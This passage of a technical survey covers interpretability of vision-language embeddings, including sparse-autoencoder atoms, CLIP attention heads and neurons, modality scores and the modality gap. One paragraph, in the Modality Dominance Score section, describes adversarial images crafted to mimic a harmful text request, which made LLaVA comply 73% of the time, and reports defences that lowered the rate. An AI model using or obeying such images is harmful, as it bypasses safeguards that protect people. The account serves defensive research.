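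They then derive a hierarchy from the atoms that occur together. Let $S_j$ be the set of patches on which atom $j$ is active, and $a_j(p)$ its activation on patch $p$. Atom $i$ becomes a parent of atom $j$ if

$$C(i\mid j)=\frac{\sum_{p\in S_i\cap S_j}a_j(p)}{\sum_{p\in S_j}a_j(p)}$$

exceeds a threshold. Suppose an atom for sailboats has activations of 2, 1 and 1 on three patches, and an atom for ships is active on the first two. Then $C$ is 3/4 from ships to sailboats. The value in the other direction will be low if the atom for ships is also active on many ferries. Counting patches instead of images matters here, because "field" occurs in most pictures of cows without being a broader term for "cow".

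A child may be a special case of its parent, such as "leatherback turtle" under "turtle", or a part of it, such as "turtle shell". The calculation doesn't distinguish the two.

The hierarchy also helps with naming. In a Matryoshka SAE, later atoms add detail to what earlier atoms have already rebuilt. The vector of the leatherback atom may therefore contain only the difference between a leatherback and turtles in general, and the word nearest to that difference could be almost anything. Wittenmayer and colleagues add the vectors of the parents and the decoder's offset $b$ before searching for a name:

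$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{w\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\Bigl(p_j+\sum_{i\,\text{parent of}\,j}p_i+b,\ T(w)\Bigr)$$

This corrects one cause of mismatch between an atom's direction and its images, but a wrong parent will now also affect the child's name.

Five people rated each of about 1,000 atoms by looking at the images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions marked. They found more than half of the atoms mostly or completely consistent, and most of the parent-child pairs mostly or fully related. Among pairs of consistent and related atoms, GPT-5.5's judgments matched the direction of the relationship in 80% of cases. The names were significantly closer to people's own descriptions than names drawn at random from the same list, but that is an easy baseline to beat. Wittenmayer and colleagues say the naming could be improved.

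Because the atoms have positions, they can help explain segmentation and captioning as well as classification. In segmentation, a model assigns a category to every pixel. The usual measure is the area where prediction and annotation overlap divided by the area that either one covers. The average over eight datasets was 41.3% with the vectors that the SAE rebuilt and 41.4% with the smoothed CLIP vectors, so each decision becomes a weighted sum of atoms with almost no loss of accuracy. ImageNet classification accuracy was slightly lower than with the original embeddings, at 78.9% compared with 80.2%. In a captioning model built on the atoms, removing "cake" removed the cake from the caption but kept the drink.

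### What each attention head adds to the embedding

CLIP's image encoder also has built-in parts that an analyst can examine without training anything. Its transformer versions process the image patches together with an extra vector, the class token, which becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads that copy information between positions. The MLP block contains the neurons and processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vectors it receives.

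The final embedding is therefore a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it as

$$M(I)=P\,[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

leaving aside a normalisation step. $[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}$ is the initial class token, $\mathrm{MSA}^l$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^l$ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer $l$, and the matrix $P$ converts everything to the space that images and text share. Attention splits further into heads $h$ and positions $i$:

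$$P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ before the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention the head gives it, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's fixed matrix. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over all positions gives one head's contribution, and summing it over heads and layers gives one patch's contribution. The dot product of a patch's contribution with a text embedding measures how much the patch raises the match with the text. Heatmaps made this way located objects better than six earlier methods on an ImageNet segmentation test, with 75.2% of pixels correct compared with 70.3% for the next best.

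Most of the sum comes from a few terms. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all MLPs with their averages over many images (mean-ablation), ImageNet accuracy fell by only one to three points. Doing the same for all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. In the large model they studied, those four layers contain 64 heads.

Their TextSpan algorithm finds words for each head:

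1. Record the head's contribution for many images, and embed a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT.
2. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and choose the description whose values vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

The choice by variance excludes descriptions that match every image equally well. For some heads, the first five descriptions clearly have a common theme:

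| Theme | Examples from the head's list |
|---|---|
| Colour | "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Shape | "An isosceles triangle", "A semicircular arch" |
| Texture | "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| Counting | "Image with four people", "An image of the number 10" |
| Places in the world | "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Letters | "A photo with the letter V" |

With 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by its average, ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. The descriptions therefore cover most of the information needed to classify these images.

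The themes are less certain. Gandelsman and colleagues assigned them by hand. They had also asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, which makes those themes easier to find. They report that not every head has a single theme, possibly because some heads work only in combination with others. The counting head's list also mixes groups of people with written numerals, which are different things to recognise.

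Removing heads gives a test that doesn't depend on how convincing the lists look. On Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the heads they had labelled as concerning location, in order to stop CLIP from relying on the background. For comparison they removed ten random heads, and reported the best of five attempts. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background did worst:

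| CLIP model | Unchanged | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Large | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| Huge | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped more than removing random heads in all three models, which is good evidence that their labels are meaningful. But in the base model, the best random removal produced more than half of the twelve-point improvement, so the whole gain shouldn't be credited to the heads' role. The improvement in the huge model was small, so knowing the heads' roles doesn't guarantee a repair.

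### What single neurons add

Judged by their direct contributions, CLIP's neurons seem unimportant, since averaging out the MLPs barely matters. But later attention heads read what the neurons add and pass it on. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measure this route from a neuron through the later heads to the embedding. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, the second-order effect is

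$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\bigl(u_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\bigr)\bigl(P\,W^{l',h}w_n\bigr)$$

where $u_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $w_n$ is the fixed vector it adds there. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second is the same for every image.

Switching neurons off would hide much of their second-order effect because later layers compensate. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% after ordinary mean-ablation of one late layer in a small CLIP model, but 29.6% after removing only the second-order effects of the same neurons.

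Each neuron's effect was large for fewer than 2% of images and pointed in roughly the same direction each time. That direction accounted for 48% of the variation on average, and replacing every effect with its component along that direction hardly changed accuracy. So a neuron, like an atom, has a single direction that can be described with text. Gandelsman and colleagues rebuilt each direction from text embeddings with a variant of matching pursuit, this time allowing negative weights.

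The resulting descriptions often mix unrelated concepts. One neuron's strongest texts concerned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, and its description from a list of common words included "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Gandelsman and colleagues used such mixtures to generate pictures that mislead CLIP, by including objects that share a neuron with the wrong class. The mixing also means that short descriptions can mislead, because each neuron's full description had 128 texts and the first four may suggest a more coherent neuron than the rest would.

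### CLIP-Dissect: naming neurons in other networks

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names a neuron from its pattern of activation. This works for networks without a text encoder, whose neurons have no direction that can be compared with words. The method runs a set of unlabelled images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each one. CLIP scores the same images against every word in a vocabulary, and the neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

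Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare the two patterns, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng choose the word $t$ that maximises

$$\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most. The first term favours words that fit those images, and the second penalises words that fit images in general. Their preferred version, SoftWPMI, replaces the sharp boundary of $B_k$ with a probability that each image belongs to it.

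The neurons in a classifier's last layer allow an objective check of the names, because training ties each neuron to a known class. This also makes them an easy case. For a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name to 58% of the 267 neurons whose names were in its vocabulary, compared with 44% for an older method that requires images with labels for every pixel. For 500 random neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged the description a good match 65.5% of the time.

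The names CLIP-Dissect assigns depend on the images and words it is given as well as on the neuron. For an ImageNet classifier, the similarity between assigned and true names (1 means identical) was 0.53 with 20,000 common words and ImageNet pictures. It was 0.37 when the small pictures of CIFAR-100 were used instead. CLIP's weaknesses also carry over. If CLIP can't distinguish left from right, CLIP-Dissect won't identify a neuron that does.

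### Choosing between atoms, heads and neurons

Atoms suit a search for specific content, such as arch bridges or corroded metal, because there are thousands of them and each tends to be narrower than a neuron. They require training an SAE, and the explanation covers only the part of the embedding that the SAE reconstructs. In the Matryoshka SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained with $K=20$, the reconstruction missed about a fifth to a third of the last layer's variance, so an analyst should check the remainder before concluding that a concept is absent. An SAE trained on both images and text also has atoms that activate for only one of the two, which can't be determined from a name based on images alone. An analyst also needs to compare atoms with random directions before attributing their meaning to the training.

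Heads are better for broad properties. There are few enough to inspect by hand, and the embedding is a sum of contributions from the heads and the other blocks, so an analyst can remove one head without the reconstruction error of an SAE. But a head for places can't separate Seoul from Cyprus when only one causes a problem. The Waterbirds figures for heads and atoms don't show which works better, since one experiment used zero-shot CLIP and the other used a classifier trained on a stricter version of the dataset.

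Naming neurons is useful when the question is about the network's own units, such as why ablating a layer changes a prediction. In CLIP, the second-order direction describes what a neuron contributes to the embedding. For a network without text, CLIP-Dissect describes when the neuron activates. An atom can be described in both ways, so it makes sense to compute both descriptions and, if they disagree, to show the images without a name.

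## Telling shared concepts from single-modality concepts

To find out whether an atom activates for images, text or both, an analyst can run images and their captions through an SAE trained on both and compare how strongly each modality activates the atom.

### A modality score

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, use energy for this comparison, which is the average squared activation of an atom. For atom $j$ and $N$ images $x_i$, the energy is

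$$E_j^{\text{img}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_j(x_i)^2$$

and $E_j^{\text{txt}}$ is the same average over captions. A simple modality score is the images' share of the total:

$$\mu_j=\frac{E_j^{\text{img}}}{E_j^{\text{img}}+E_j^{\text{txt}}}$$

It is 1 for an atom that activates only for images, 0 for one that activates only for text, and 0.5 for equal energy. Take three atoms and invented activations on four images and their four captions:

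| Atom | Images | Captions | Image energy | Caption energy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| blurred background | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.00 |
| safari | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

Squaring gives more weight to a few strong activations than to many weak ones. With plain averages, "safari" would score 0.50, because its mean activation is 0.225 in both modalities. Papers differ on whether they square activations, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

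A score of 0.5 doesn't prove that an atom represents a shared concept, because an atom that activates for pictures of zebras and captions about trains could also score 0.5. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, propose a version of the monosemanticity score that compares the images that activate an atom with the captions that activate it, instead of comparing the images with one another. The atom for zebras and trains would get a low value, and an atom that never activates for both modalities gets 0.

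### What activates an atom and what the atom encodes

Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish the inputs that activate an atom from the information it carries. The "blurred background" atom activates only for images, and captions rarely mention blur, so the information it carries is also largely specific to images. But an atom that activates only for photographs of zebras would also score 1.00, even though captions often mention zebras. Text about zebras may activate a different atom. This is called the modality split, where a single concept has one atom for images and another for text.

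A modality score therefore can't identify modality-specific information. Identifying it requires checking, on matched images and captions, whether anything on the text side changes with the image atom.

### Mostly single-modality atoms in four models

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learned by predicting its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO. They compared five dictionary-learning methods and chose BatchTopK, which balanced sparsity and accurate reconstruction slightly better than the others.

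They first checked whether the atoms were reproducible. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, starting from different random weights. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the atoms one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible. The average similarity was only 0.16, which would normally be a reason to distrust the dictionary. But 512 atoms accounted for about 99% of all activation, and when they compared only the top 512 from each run, the similarity was 0.92. (Papadimitriou and colleagues also call this quantity energy, but they average the activations without squaring them.)

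The frequently used atoms represented concepts such as "red" and "two women". Some rare atoms were also coherent, such as one for yaks, but another training run might not find them. An analyst who reports a rare atom should check that it reappears after retraining.

The raw count of image-only atoms also depends partly on the ratio of images to texts in the SAE's training data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied this ratio from five images per text to five texts per image, the numbers of image and text atoms shifted accordingly, while the high-energy atoms stayed much the same.

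In all four models, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1. Weighting each atom by its energy strengthened this pattern, so the atoms that contribute most to the reconstruction are almost all single-modality.

The atoms' directions are less clearly divided by modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected every embedding onto each atom's direction and measured how accurately the result separated images from text. An accuracy of 100% means the direction distinguishes the modalities, and 50% means it is unrelated to modality. Many high-energy atoms were close to 100%, but a substantial number of atoms were close to 50%, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

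An atom can activate for only one modality even though its direction is neutral between them, because an SAE sets weak activations to zero. Suppose the cutoff is 0.30, and the zebra atom's value before the cutoff is 0.33 for a typical zebra photograph and 0.28 for a typical zebra caption. The atom then activates only for photographs. Yet most images and captions have nothing to do with zebras and get values near 0, so the direction hardly separates images from text overall. Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate this explanation with a diagram. Lowering the cutoff for one modality could test it.

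They take the neutral directions as a sign of meaning that images and text share. That is plausible, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction. Comparing the atoms with random directions would strengthen the evidence.

### The Bridge Score

To find image atoms and text atoms that belong together, Papadimitriou and colleagues define the Bridge Score. For atoms $i$ and $j$ with directions $p_i$ and $p_j$, and $N$ matching pairs of an image $x_n$ and a text $y_n$, it is

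$$B_{ij}=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_i(x_n)\,a_j(y_n)\right)\cos(p_i,p_j)$$

The first factor is high if the two atoms activate for the same pairs, and the second is high if they point in similar directions. Suppose an image atom for surfboards has activations of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on four images, and a text atom for surfing has activations of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0 on their captions. The first factor is 0.15, so if the cosine is 0.6, the score is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. A text atom for beaches with the same activations but a cosine of 0.1 would score 0.015.

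The surfboard atom had high Bridge Scores with a cluster of text atoms for related descriptions. Matching each image atom to exactly one text atom would miss such relationships. However, the Bridge Score doesn't correct for how often an atom activates, so two atoms that are active for almost every input can score high even if they have nothing particular in common.

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that pairs of single-modality atoms help to align images with text. Dhimoïla and colleagues dispute this, finding that shared atoms account for the entire alignment when the SAE is trained to give matching images and captions similar activations. Since the two groups used different SAEs, their disagreement may stem partly from the SAEs rather than the vision-language models.

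### Why one concept gets two atoms

Kaushik and colleagues define a completely split dictionary as one in which no image and text ever activate the same atom. The activations for an image and a class name would then always have a similarity of 0, so zero-shot classification would be impossible. Real SAEs are less extreme. With an ordinary Top-K SAE on CLIP, classification from the activations reached 30.3% on ImageNet, compared with 68.6% from the original embeddings.

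They also prove that if a dictionary is completely split but matching embeddings point in similar directions, there is another dictionary in which every matching pair shares an atom. They conclude that the split is partly a side effect of training SAEs only to reconstruct embeddings. The proof gives this conclusion limited support, because the new dictionary may need an extra atom for every image-text pair. Three million pairs could require three million more atoms, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a shared dictionary of practical size.

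Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, explain why reconstruction favours the split. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then looked for atoms that activated for the same COCO image-caption pairs. An image atom and a text atom for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.58, and for two policeman atoms it was 0.50. Across CLIP, SigLIP 2 and two other dual encoders, pairs of atoms with higher correlations tended to have more similar directions, but even pairs with correlations above 0.8 generally didn't point the same way.

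If a concept's image direction and text direction have cosine $\rho$, the best single atom for both lies halfway between them. It misses a share of

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared length in each modality. For baseball that is 21%, whereas two separate atoms would miss nothing. An SAE with enough atoms therefore reduces its error by splitting the concept, and a penalty for doing so has to trade accuracy for sharing.

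The measured angles may overstate the difference within CLIP. Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings also differ in their rare atoms, as the 0.16 for SigLIP 2 shows, so the angle between matched atoms from two image SAEs would be a useful baseline. The two baseball atoms may also differ slightly in meaning, for example if one responds to stadiums and the other to team names.

### The Modality Dominance Score

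Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, score the individual numbers in an embedding, which they call features. For one feature, let $u_n$ and $v_n$ be its absolute values in the image embedding and the text embedding of pair $n$. Over $N$ pairs, the Modality Dominance Score is

$$\mathrm{MDS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{u_n}{u_n+v_n}$$

It scores each feature by averaging its image share across pairs. Features more than one standard deviation above the mean score count as image-dominant, those more than one below as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. These cutoffs are relative to each model. If the mean were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.05, a feature with a score of 0.54 would count as text-dominant even though images activate it more than text does.

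The study compared four models with 1,024 features each: CLIP; DeCLIP, which also learns from image-image and text-text comparisons; CLIP with a sparse autoencoder (SAE); and CLIP with a small added network trained to produce non-negative features (NCL). CLIP's scores were skewed towards images, and the SAE's were the most balanced between images and text.

Yan and colleagues described each group using two randomly chosen features. The image-dominant features responded to repeated patterns and blue water scenes, the text-dominant ones to affectionate couples and strong emotion, including words such as "terrifying", and the cross-modal ones to outdoor activities and outdoor scenery. Six features are too few to characterise the groups. They also compared image-dominant and text-dominant features more broadly, by measuring how similar each feature's top 20 images were to one another, and did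 the same for texts. In plain CLIP, neither group was more coherent in its own modality (the differences were −0.007 for images and −0.017 for text). The differences were 0.005 and 0.146 with the SAE, and 0.043 and 0.210 with NCL, so the labels are more informative for text than for images.

Yan and colleagues also set features of a larger CLIP model to zero and trained classifiers on what remained:

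| Features removed | Image classification | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 426 random | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 text-dominant | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random | 75.6% | 69.3% |
| 44 cross-modal | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| 44 random | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Removing a modality's own features hurt performance most, as expected, but by at most one point more than removing random features. Only 44 of the 1,024 features here are cross-modal, which is odd because the paper describes cross-modal features as the majority.

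An experiment with adversarial images showed a larger effect. These were ordinary-looking pictures altered so that their embeddings resembled those of a written harmful request, and they got LLaVA to comply 73% of the time. Yan and colleagues then altered the images again to bring a chosen group of features closer to those of a harmless picture. Changing text-dominant features reduced the success rate the most, to 25%, even though the input was an image. The rate fell to 35% with cross-modal features, 63% with image-dominant features and 54% with a random selection.

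Yan and colleagues saw a similar result when they mixed features from a photograph of a horse into the prompt of an image generator. Text-dominant features transferred the horse, while image-dominant ones transferred details such as the background. Images can therefore also carry the information in text-dominant features. The same distinction between activation and content applies to atoms. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only CLIP-like models and had no human raters.

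### Where the modality gap comes from

Liang and colleagues tested how much random starting weights and contrastive training each contribute to the modality gap. They trained two small CLIP models from scratch on COCO. One started with a gap of 1.19 between its average image and text embeddings. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings to reduce the gap to 0.04. After training, the second model's gap was 57% as large as the first's. The starting weights therefore affect the size of the gap, at least in a small experiment with batches of 64 pairs, but training can produce a gap even when there is almost none at the start.

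*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also reports a gap in models that start without one, and finds evidence that contrastive training can narrow an existing gap. It concludes that initialisation can't be the main cause and instead proposes that the gap arises because images contain more information than their captions. The caption "a zebra in a field" fits thousands of photographs with different light, poses and backgrounds. The image encoder can represent those details, but the text encoder can't because the caption omits them. On this account, captions that mention more of the image should lead to a smaller gap.

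Unequal information also limits a proof by Lee and colleagues. They show that if the embeddings of a matching image and caption point in different directions, at least one concept must have different image and text directions. But the proof assumes that the image and caption contain the same concepts in the same strengths. Without that assumption, the embeddings can differ just because the image shows grass that the caption doesn't mention.

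*Two Effects, One Trigger* also found that only a few embedding dimensions drive the gap. This describes where the gap is, not how it arose. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, removing those dimensions makes the model perform worse and still leaves a large gap. The removed dimensions must therefore also contain useful information, and other dimensions must contribute to the gap.

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* lists two further proposals, that the gap results from insufficient training and that it is inherent in the contrastive loss. Of the explanations with evidence here, unequal information best fits the finding that a gap appears even when there is none at initialisation, though Liang and colleagues' result is consistent with initialisation making the gap larger.

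### What the usual measures of the gap miss

The distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding can be zero even when no image has the same embedding as a caption. For example, if two images are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two captions are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are (0, 0).

Another measure is linear separability, the accuracy of the best flat boundary between images and text. It reaches 100% whether the two sets are far apart or barely separated, so it is a poor measure of the gap's size. It can also miss a difference in shape. In the example with four points, no straight line separates the images from the captions, but comparing the absolute values of the two coordinates separates them perfectly.

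Dhimoïla and colleagues found that in real models the difference in averages accounts for most of the gap between image and text embeddings and most of their linear separability, but only part of the mismatch between their distributions. The rest of the mismatch comes from modality-specific information, and shifting one set of embeddings towards the other does not remove that information.

Both measures are also unaffected by which caption belongs to which image. Shuffling the captions would not change the averages or the separating boundary, but the share of images closest to their own caption would fall to chance.

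## Separating an embedding into shared, image-only and text-only parts

Once an analyst has sorted the atoms of a dictionary into shared ones ($S$), image-only ones ($I$) and text-only ones ($T$), every rebuilt embedding is a sum of three parts (leaving out the SAE's offset):

$$\hat v=\sum_{j\in S}a_j\,p_j+\sum_{j\in I}a_j\,p_j+\sum_{j\in T}a_j\,p_j$$

For a photograph of a zebra, the shared part should contain "zebra" and "grass", the image-only part might contain the blurred background, and the text-only part should be close to zero. With an ordinary SAE, "zebra" often ends up in the image-only part because of the modality split. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how they train a common dictionary, by training two dictionaries and matching them afterwards, and by training the vision-language model itself to produce sparse embeddings.

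### The Iso-Energy assumption

Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings equally well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't identify the right one. Dhimoïla and colleagues add a criterion called the Iso-Energy assumption. If images and text share a concept, its atom should have the same energy (average squared activation) in both, $E_j^{\text{img}}=E_j^{\text{txt}}$. Atoms for content that only one modality carries are exempt. The assumption is an idealisation. For example, grass appears in many photographs whose captions don't mention it.

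To encourage shared atoms, they add an alignment term to the SAE's usual loss. For a batch of $b$ matching images $x_i$ and captions $y_i$, with activations $a(x_i)$ and $a(y_i)$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\bigl(a(x_i),\,a(y_i)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 0 if a zebra photograph activates only atom 1 and its caption activates only atom 2, and 1 if both activate only atom 1. The alignment term is stricter than the assumption. An atom that activates for pictures of zebras and captions about trains can satisfy the assumption, but it can't raise the cosine because it never activates for both an image and its caption.

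The weight $\beta$ has a narrow useful range. In tests on CLIP, the term had almost no effect below $10^{-4}$. Above $10^{-3}$, the SAE learned atoms that were active for every input, which makes all activations look alike without representing any concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore try values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ and keep the largest one that lowers the explained variance by less than 0.05, which was about $10^{-4}$. They list the sensitivity to $\beta$ as a limitation, so anyone who uses the method on another model should repeat the search and check for atoms that are always active.

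### A check with known atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues also generated artificial embeddings with similarity statistics like CLIP's, for which they knew the true atoms. They paired each learned atom with a true one and averaged the cosine similarity of their activation patterns, a measure they call matching accuracy:

| Image and text directions of a shared concept | Ordinary SAE | With alignment term |
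|---|---|---|
| Practically identical (cosine 0.999) | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Clearly different | 0.83 | 0.81 |

All four SAEs reproduced at least 99% of the variance, so reconstruction error would not have revealed that one of them had learned mostly the wrong atoms. An alignment term could create false shared atoms, but the second row shows that it didn't here. Still, 0.52 is far from full recovery. The check also covers only two cases and provides little evidence about concepts whose directions are similar but not identical.

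### Results on six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained two SAEs for each of six dual encoders, one with the alignment term and one without it, on a million LAION embeddings. All were matching pursuit SAEs with 20 active atoms per input. To measure how much shared atoms contribute to alignment, they summed the Bridge Scores of all atom pairs that include at least one shared atom, then divided by the sum for pairs in which both atoms are single-modality. OpenCLIP, in the table, is an open reproduction of CLIP.

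| Model | Ratio, ordinary SAE | Ratio, with alignment term | Increase | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 12.9 times | 85.9% → 83.7% |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 | 2.6 times | 79.3% → 78.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.9 times | 75.4% → 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 1.9 times | 75.5% → 74.7% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 1.6 times | 78.8% → 78.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.1 times | 88.4% → 88.5% |

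The ratio rose for every model with little loss in reconstruction quality. The paper describes the rise as more than tenfold across models, but that is true only of the smaller CLIP model. Even there, the rise overstates the benefit of the alignment term, because matching pursuit starts from an unusually low ratio. An ordinary Top-K SAE on the same embeddings had a ratio of 1.98 without the alignment term. With larger dictionaries and 50 active atoms, a BatchTopK SAE without the term reached 2.71, and the matching pursuit SAE with the term reached 2.69. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting a weakness of matching pursuit, although matching pursuit reproduces more of the variance.

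Pairs with a shared atom account for about 60% of the total Bridge Score in SigLIP 2 (a ratio of 1.48) and 94% in the large OpenCLIP model, so the claim that shared atoms carry the entire alignment is also too strong on this measure. "Shared" is defined broadly, as any modality score between 0.05 and 0.95, but Dhimoïla and colleagues report that moving these limits changes little because most scores lie close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

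### Closing the modality gap by removing atoms

The strongest single-modality atoms are nearly identical. In one SAE, the strongest text-only atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Nearly every text activated one of them, and none activated more than one. They are best understood as slight variations of a constant vector that marks an embedding as text.

Weaker single-modality atoms are more specific. Some image-only atoms activate for badly cropped pictures or logos, and some text-only atoms activate for news or strings of names. Other image-only atoms activate for sports or famous people, which captions can easily mention, so these atoms may be artifacts of splitting the atoms by modality.

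Dhimoïla and colleagues set the activations of all single-modality atoms to zero and rebuilt the embeddings from the shared atoms. For CLIP on LAION, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding fell from 0.72 to 0.04. They also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the image embeddings would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the text embeddings. It fell from 0.68 to 0.36. Mean-centring also brought the averages together, but left the Wasserstein distance at 0.69.

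Removing atoms could also remove information that helps match images with captions. The table gives top-1 accuracy for retrieval among 256 image-text pairs and for zero-shot classification on ImageNet, first with embeddings rebuilt from all atoms and then with embeddings rebuilt from shared atoms only.

| Model | LAION retrieval | COCO retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.2% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 43.0% | 35.0% → 34.0% |
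| CLIP, large | 90.9% → 89.1% | 56.6% → 53.6% | 47.2% → 47.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.2% → 93.3% | 61.7% → 57.5% | 40.0% → 40.1% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 96.4% → 96.4% | 67.8% → 63.3% | 50.4% → 52.4% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% → 90.1% | 63.6% → 58.1% | 46.6% → 48.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% → 31.3% | 63.6% → 60.0% | 44.8% → 46.0% |

According to the abstract, removing these atoms closes the gap "without harming performance". That is fair for ImageNet and most models on LAION, but CLIP lost 12 points on LAION, and every model lost between 3 and 10 points on COCO. By contrast, centring left average COCO retrieval almost unchanged.

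Rebuilding CLIP's embeddings from all of the SAE's atoms lowers ImageNet classification accuracy from 60% to 35%, a larger drop than the removal causes.

Removing the image-only part of an image embedding changes the order of two captions only if that part favours one caption by more than the shared part favours the other. Suppose the shared part contributes 0.30 to the image's similarity with caption A and 0.26 to its similarity with caption B. If the image-only part adds 0.01 to A and 0.02 to B, A ranks first with or without it. If it adds 0.01 to A and 0.07 to B, B ranks first before the removal (0.33 against 0.31) and A ranks first after it. Dhimoïla and colleagues expect such flips to be rare because image-only directions are nearly at right angles to text. However, the losses on COCO suggest that some of the removed atoms helped to find the right caption.

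### From a ruby to a sapphire

Separating the parts also changes what happens when someone edits an image embedding with words. To search for a sapphire with a picture of a ruby, one can add the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of the picture. But the caption's embedding includes the constant vector that marks it as text, so the sum lands in a region where there are no images. Dhimoïla and colleagues add only the shared part of the caption:

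$$q=\hat v_{\text{ruby}}+\sum_{j\in S}a_j(\text{caption})\,p_j$$

They tested this on FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing pictures with captions that describe how one garment differs from another. They first checked how well a simple classifier, based on the distance to the tenth-nearest target image, could distinguish edited embeddings from those of real target images. Its accuracy was 86% to 99% when the edits used the full caption and 61% to 77% when they used the shared part, where 50% is chance. (For CLIP, the paper gives both 77% and 63%.) Edits using the shared part therefore resemble image embeddings much more than edits using the full caption, but most are still recognisable as edits.

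Search results hardly improved. The average of recall in the first 10 results and recall in the first 50 rose by 0.2 points for three of the six models, and the largest gain was 1.8 points, for SigLIP. Subtracting the average text embedding from the caption's embedding would remove the constant vector more simply and would be a useful comparison for both tests.

### The group-sparse loss

Kaushik and colleagues encourage shared atoms with a different penalty. For a matching image $x$ and caption $y$, it is

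$$\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{a_j(x)^2+a_j(y)^2}$$

If the image and the caption each activate a separate atom with strength 1, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If they activate the same atom, it is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, so sharing an atom lowers the penalty. The sum falls to 0 if they activate no atom, so the SAE stops representing the concept when $\lambda$ is large enough.

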